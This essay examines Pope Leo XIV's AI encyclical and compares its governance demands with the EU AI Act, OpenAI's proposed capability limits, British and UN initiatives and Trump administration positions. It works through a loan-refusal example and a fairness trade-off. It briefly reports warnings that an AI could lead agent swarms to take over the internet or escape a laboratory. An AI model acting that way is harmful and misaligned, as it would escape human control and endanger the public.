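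Even with publication and testing, the company still chooses the values. The public can share that choice only if it has some way to change the values as well as read them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the results. The experiment showed that the method is workable, but it fell well short of Leo's condition because the company had set the terms, nothing obliged it to use the results in its products, and people outside the United States had no vote.

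Dividing the work looks more realistic than holding a referendum on every principle. Legislatures could set minimum rules, such as a ban on manipulating users or deceiving them about what they are talking to. Independent bodies could hear complaints about how a developer handles disputed questions, and users could adjust much of the rest. The developer's staff would still make thousands of small decisions as they write training examples and grade the model's answers. Because the public could not make all of these decisions itself, Leo's condition is best read as a demand that others be able to inspect and overrule them.

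### An AI company at the launch

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on the inner workings of AI models, spoke beside Leo when the Vatican presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said these incentives will always influence people in the industry, however sincere they are, so it is very important for outsiders to watch closely and criticise. Below the speech, Anthropic's website links to news that the company had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, which gives some idea of the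 commercial pressure.

Olah also made a point similar to Leo's about alignment. He said that the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large, more than computer science, should decide what character an AI model has and how it interacts with the world. He asked how countries outside the few that develop AI would share in its gains, and said no mechanism for this exists.

The Next Web reported in *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* that no leader of a major AI firm had made this argument on such a platform before. The admission is significant because people in business seldom say in public that their own good intentions are unreliable. But Olah asked for less than Leo does. He wanted "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", and never mentioned regulation, liability or inspection. Critics cannot compel a lab to change, as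 a court order can. OSV News also found the speech humble and open to collaboration, but saw "stark differences" between the industry's realities and what Leo had asked for.

Some coverage treated Olah's presence as odd. Fortune (2026) called him a "curious speaker", a self-declared atheist and billionaire who had co-founded one of the world's most valuable AI companies. The Decoder, in *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, was sceptical of his message and wrote that he "couldn't resist" suggesting that language models might be more than statistical systems. Olah had told the audience that his team finds evidence of introspection in models, and internal states that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief, but said he did not know what that meant.

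Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defended the invitation. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, he said Olah was "probably the right person" out of everyone in the industry whom the Vatican could have chosen. That is a fair answer to the complaint that Olah was the wrong guest, but not to the worry that a company gains prestige from appearing beside the pope at the launch of a text in which he asks governments to restrain companies like it.

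Four months later it emerged that Olah had nearly stayed away from the launch. According to a *New York Times* report that Hale (2026) relayed in *NYT*, he saw an advance copy days beforehand and proposed withdrawing because of what it said about AI consciousness. Anthropic then lobbied the pope's advisers, according to Hale's headline. The Catholic Herald covered the same episode in *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), and Catholic Culture did so under the headline *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. The disagreement matters for governance because Leo fears that treating AI systems as persons would obscure human responsibility. If Hale is right that the pope held his ground, Anthropic got a platform at the launch without gaining control over the text.

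### Disarming AI

Leo's call to disarm AI concerns both monopoly control and the kind of competition that Olah described. In paragraph 110 he says that regulation alone is insufficient. Rules can limit what competitors do without removing their reasons to race. A company can obey every safety rule and still release each model early because it fears a rival, and a government can regulate chatbots strictly while exempting its own army.

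The two halves of the idea are in tension, because the usual remedy for a monopoly is more competition, and more competitors could make the race faster. Leo's position is consistent only if he distinguishes between firms that compete to serve customers and firms that compete to control the technology everyone else depends on. Competition authorities draw a similar line when they let a company win customers with a better product but forbid it to shut rivals out. No comparable authority exists for rivalry between states.

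Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, has described the race in harsher terms than Leo has. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* quotes him calling it a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

Leo's own message that month was gentler. He sent it to AI4Peace, a conference at Rome's Pontifical Lateran University on how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts. The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026) reports that Father Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, read it aloud on 21 September. Leo called for AI that would "strengthen the bonds that unite the human family" and said that its development needs a vision inspired by "wisdom and charity". The published extracts contain no new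 demand on governments or companies, but they add a positive purpose to the idea of disarmament. Leo returned to that purpose on 2 December, when he encouraged Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", as the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'* reports.

Cardinal Parolin was more concrete at the Italian Parliament on 16 September. The Catholic Herald reported that he worried some countries wanted to "go it alone" on AI and called for common rules that everyone would help establish. Two days earlier, US President Donald Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and claimed that his administration already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Even if it does, that power covers only one country's firms, while Leo's call to disarm AI is addressed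 to competing governments as well as the companies they oversee.

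## How do his positions compare with secular debates on AI governance?

Governments, companies and campaigners who agree that AI needs rules still disagree about what should trigger a duty, who decides, whether the rules should be binding and how fast development should go. Leo is close to European law on what should trigger a duty. He shares a concern for human control with the British government and OpenAI. He is furthest from the Trump administration, above all on the pace of development.

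### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose a bank refuses a self-employed plumber in Lyon a €15,000 loan to replace her van because its scoring software rates her just below the cut-off. In paragraph 164 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's tests for such a decision are that people can understand and contest it, and that somebody oversees it.

A letter that gives only her score would fail the first test, because she needs a reason, such as a fall in her income over four months last year. She can then reply that she was on maternity leave, but this helps only if her reply reaches an employee who can overrule the software. Oversight examines whether the bank turns down women returning from leave more often than other applicants with the same earnings, which she cannot see from her own case. Even if she wins her appeal, the next woman returning from leave will have the same trouble unless someone checks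 for this pattern.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of this into legal duties. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer has to manage the software's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The bank has to put competent staff in charge, tell applicants that it uses the system and assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it. The plumber can ask for a clear explanation of the part the software played. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

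The Act is weaker on contesting a decision. It lets her complain to a regulator but gives her no right to a fresh decision from the bank. Europe's data protection law partly fills that gap by letting her demand human review when a lender makes a significant decision purely by automated means. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. That makes it harder for lenders to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests.

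The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to lenders on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Delaying safeguards while adoption continues is close to the reverse of what Leo asks for in paragraph 106, where he accepts slower adoption so that oversight can keep up.

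An American plumber who was refused credit for a van would already have a right to the main reasons, under a 1970s credit law that does not mention AI. Leo's first test can therefore be met without AI legislation. His reasoning also extends beyond Europe's list of high-risk uses, which leaves out private landlords who screen tenants with software, because a family refused a flat needs a reason as much as the plumber does.

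### Harm or capability?

In the loan case, both Leo and the EU start from what a decision does to a person, whether the software is a frontier model or a twenty-year-old formula. Many people who worry about the most advanced AI start instead from what a system can do, because they want duties to apply before anyone is harmed.

The EU's AI Act also takes this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to test the model and reduce serious risks, however customers use it.

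On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

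They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better predictor scores lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward that can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

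A capability limit would not protect the plumber, because the bank's software is far below any plausible threshold. Leo's tests suit decisions that somebody can examine and reverse, but they would come too late if a model helped a terrorist start an epidemic. He came closest to a capability limit on 30 October, when he said he preferred reliable systems to exceptionally powerful ones, but he gave no threshold.

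### Who decides, and do the rules bind?

OpenAI's proposal lets the laboratories agree on the limits among themselves. This is practical because their engineers know the systems best and could start before any parliament had passed a law. But the same companies would decide how much risk everyone else has to accept, and a company that left the agreement would break no law. Leo's objection to letting a few people settle the morality of AI applies at least as strongly here. Under the independent oversight he demands, someone outside the laboratories would judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

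The British government wants states to take the lead. On the same day as the OpenAI proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

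Leo has asked for most of these things, but he does not think human control is enough. If a model obeyed three executives, it would be under human control, but he would still ask who had given them their power and who shared in the gains. It is also unclear whether the compact would bind anyone. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Leo asks for laws as well as principles, and does not ask national parliaments to wait for other countries.

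On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reported that experts have two years to draft a text but that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Leo had urged the states to take concrete steps towards a ban, but the agreement does not include one.

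These initiatives resemble his requests, but that is no reason to credit him with them. The weapons talks began long before his election, and the Holy See's diplomats had already called for a ban. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the same year OpenAI and Anthropic published their first policies tying safeguards to the capabilities of their models.

### How fast, and against whom?

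The Trump administration disagrees with Leo most sharply about pace. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to remove policies he saw as barriers to American leadership in AI, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He has often warned that the United States must stay ahead of China, according to the Associated Press's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He has also called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents.

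The Associated Press reports those remarks as being about AI fears in general, so they should not be read as an official reply to the encyclical, though they do contradict its premise that AI is dangerous enough to need stronger law. But the administration has not always been dismissive of the Church. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, a year before the encyclical, Vice President JD Vance said that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. That view is compatible with opposing regulation if moral leadership means advice that is not legally binding.

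Some AI companies now sound more like Leo than President Trump does. The Associated Press reported that several companies, including Anthropic, have called for a slowdown so that safety measures can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, and the White House said they discussed Americans' concerns about the technology and how to keep the country dominant.

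The Associated Press summarises the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and a slowdown of the technology, but paragraph 106 concerns only the pace of adoption. Slower adoption would do little to reassure someone who fears Amodei's swarm, because a dangerous model could escape from a laboratory before customers adopt it.

### Where Leo stands on catastrophic risk

On the flight back from France on 28 September 2026, a journalist asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the concerns of many AI specialists seriously. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said.

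He added that he did not think the concerns were "fake news", as some had said, and mentioned a financial or other benefit, but his wording leaves it unclear whether he meant a benefit to the people raising the alarm or to those dismissing it. Lotz (2026), in *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*, contrasted the remark with Trump's talk of a hoax. The headline of Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026) focused on his request for international safeguards.

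Pope Leo's answer about Washington and Beijing was thin. He said people needed to sit down and talk, but not what the two governments should agree on or how each would verify the other's compliance. Peterson (2026), in *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*, reports that Leo also brought up the Vatican's AI commission. The commission could perhaps give the two powers a place to meet, but it was set up to coordinate the Church's own work and has little else to offer on an arms race.

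His address to Nobel Peace laureates on 2 December was milder still. In *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*, Leo XIV (2026) asked them to extend their work for peace to the responsible development and use of AI. He quoted paragraph 100 of the encyclical, which calls AI a valuable aid that requires attention, and warned that AI could become an instrument of division, domination or violence. He hoped that "the magnificence of humanity", a play on the encyclical's title, would be safe for generations to come. He did not mention extinction or estimate the probability of disaster.

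The 20% figure reported from the summit came from Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1910. At a press conference on 1 December, the day before Leo spoke, Gerson said that some experts see "up to a 20% risk that AI could destroy humanity". OSV News carried the remark in a story with the pope in its headline, so readers could easily attribute it to Leo. Gerson was citing experts' estimates, and 20% was the top of the range. In a large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

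Gerson was mainly worried about nuclear war. He said that nuclear powers are increasing the danger of a miscalculation by building AI into their military operations, and he also feared smaller states and armed groups with access to AI. He then called Leo's encyclical "perhaps the most valuable warning and appeal" for humanity to prevail. At least one peace campaigner therefore draws on Leo's text, though the claims about nuclear miscalculation are Gerson's own.

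Leo thus treats catastrophe as a serious possibility without saying how likely it is. He doesn't need an estimate to justify some precautions, since even a modest chance of losing everything is reason enough. But a government deciding whether to delay a medical model by two years needs at least a rough idea of the risks of delaying it and of releasing it. His account of accountability also works poorly for extinction risks, because it depends on people being able to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy afterward. Such risks have to be addressed by checks before training or release, and he has said much less about those than about decisions like the plumber's loan.

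### Would regulation slow useful innovation or help rivals?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and compared deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. In November 2025 he mocked Leo's appeal to AI builders in a post on X, which he later deleted.

Leo replies that lawmakers should guide innovation without hindering it, as he told Catholic legislators in August. How well that works depends on what the law requires. For about fifty years, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, and this hasn't stopped them from lending. A rule that kept a proven cancer test out of hospitals for two years would be much harder to defend, and Leo's general preference for caution gives regulators no criterion for when to stop waiting.

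Trump's worry about China also applies more to some rules than to others. A Chinese laboratory gains nothing when a French bank explains why it rejected an application, but it could gain a great deal if only American laboratories stopped training stronger models. Leo's answer is to seek common rules, but talk of shared humanity will not persuade either country's generals to slow down alone until each country can verify that the other is following those rules.

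### Are the principles too general to enforce?

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made this objection to AI ethics as a whole in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), seven years before the encyclical. He argued that AI development lacks what makes principles work in medicine, including a duty to put the patient first, proven methods for putting principles into practice and strong legal accountability. Developers can therefore all endorse fairness while continuing to do different things.

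Leo can agree with nearly all of that, because he asks for the law and outside oversight that Mittelstadt found missing. The loan example shows that legislators can turn a general demand for accountability into records, named staff and fines. But some choices remain even when everyone wants to be fair.

A bank might have two groups of 100 loan applicants, one in which 80 would repay and another in which 60 would. Its software gives each person a high or a low score. In both groups, 90% of people with high scores would repay, and 40% of people with low scores would. The bank lends only to those with high scores.

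| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Applicants with a high score, who get a loan | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants refused who would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Share of reliable applicants refused | 10% | 40% |

The software makes the same decision for applicants with the same score, yet a reliable applicant in the second group is four times as likely to be refused. The bank could equalize refusal rates for reliable applicants by using a different cut-off for each group, but then it would lend to some people and turn away others with the same score. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable unless the groups repay at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

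Leo's tests would require the bank to disclose and defend its choice, which is valuable, but they don't settle which choice it should make. He can reply that legislators must settle that, and that Social Doctrine was never meant to do it for them. The reply is sound, but it means the same applicant could get different answers in two countries that both follow Leo faithfully.

### Can a Church with its own failures advise on governance?

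Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, accepts that it is fair to ask whether an institution with such failures is well placed to advise on regulating technology. He argues that a close reading of the encyclical shows that Leo understands them. The relevant passages are paragraphs 86 to 89 and 138.

The objection cannot show that Leo's proposals are wrong. If banks ought to explain their refusals, they ought to do so regardless of what bishops have done. But the objection does affect how much trust the Church can ask for as a moral guide, and understanding a failure is not as good as correcting it.

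The history of clerical sexual abuse also supports one of Leo's main demands, independent oversight of AI companies. For decades, many bishops handled accusations internally, moved accused priests to new parishes and kept the files closed. Journalists, prosecutors and public inquiries exposed much of this. Leo wants independent oversight because an AI company that investigates its own accidents has similar reasons to protect its name. The Church would argue for this more convincingly if it accepted the same oversight of its own use of AI, which a commission made up entirely of Vatican bodies now coordinates.
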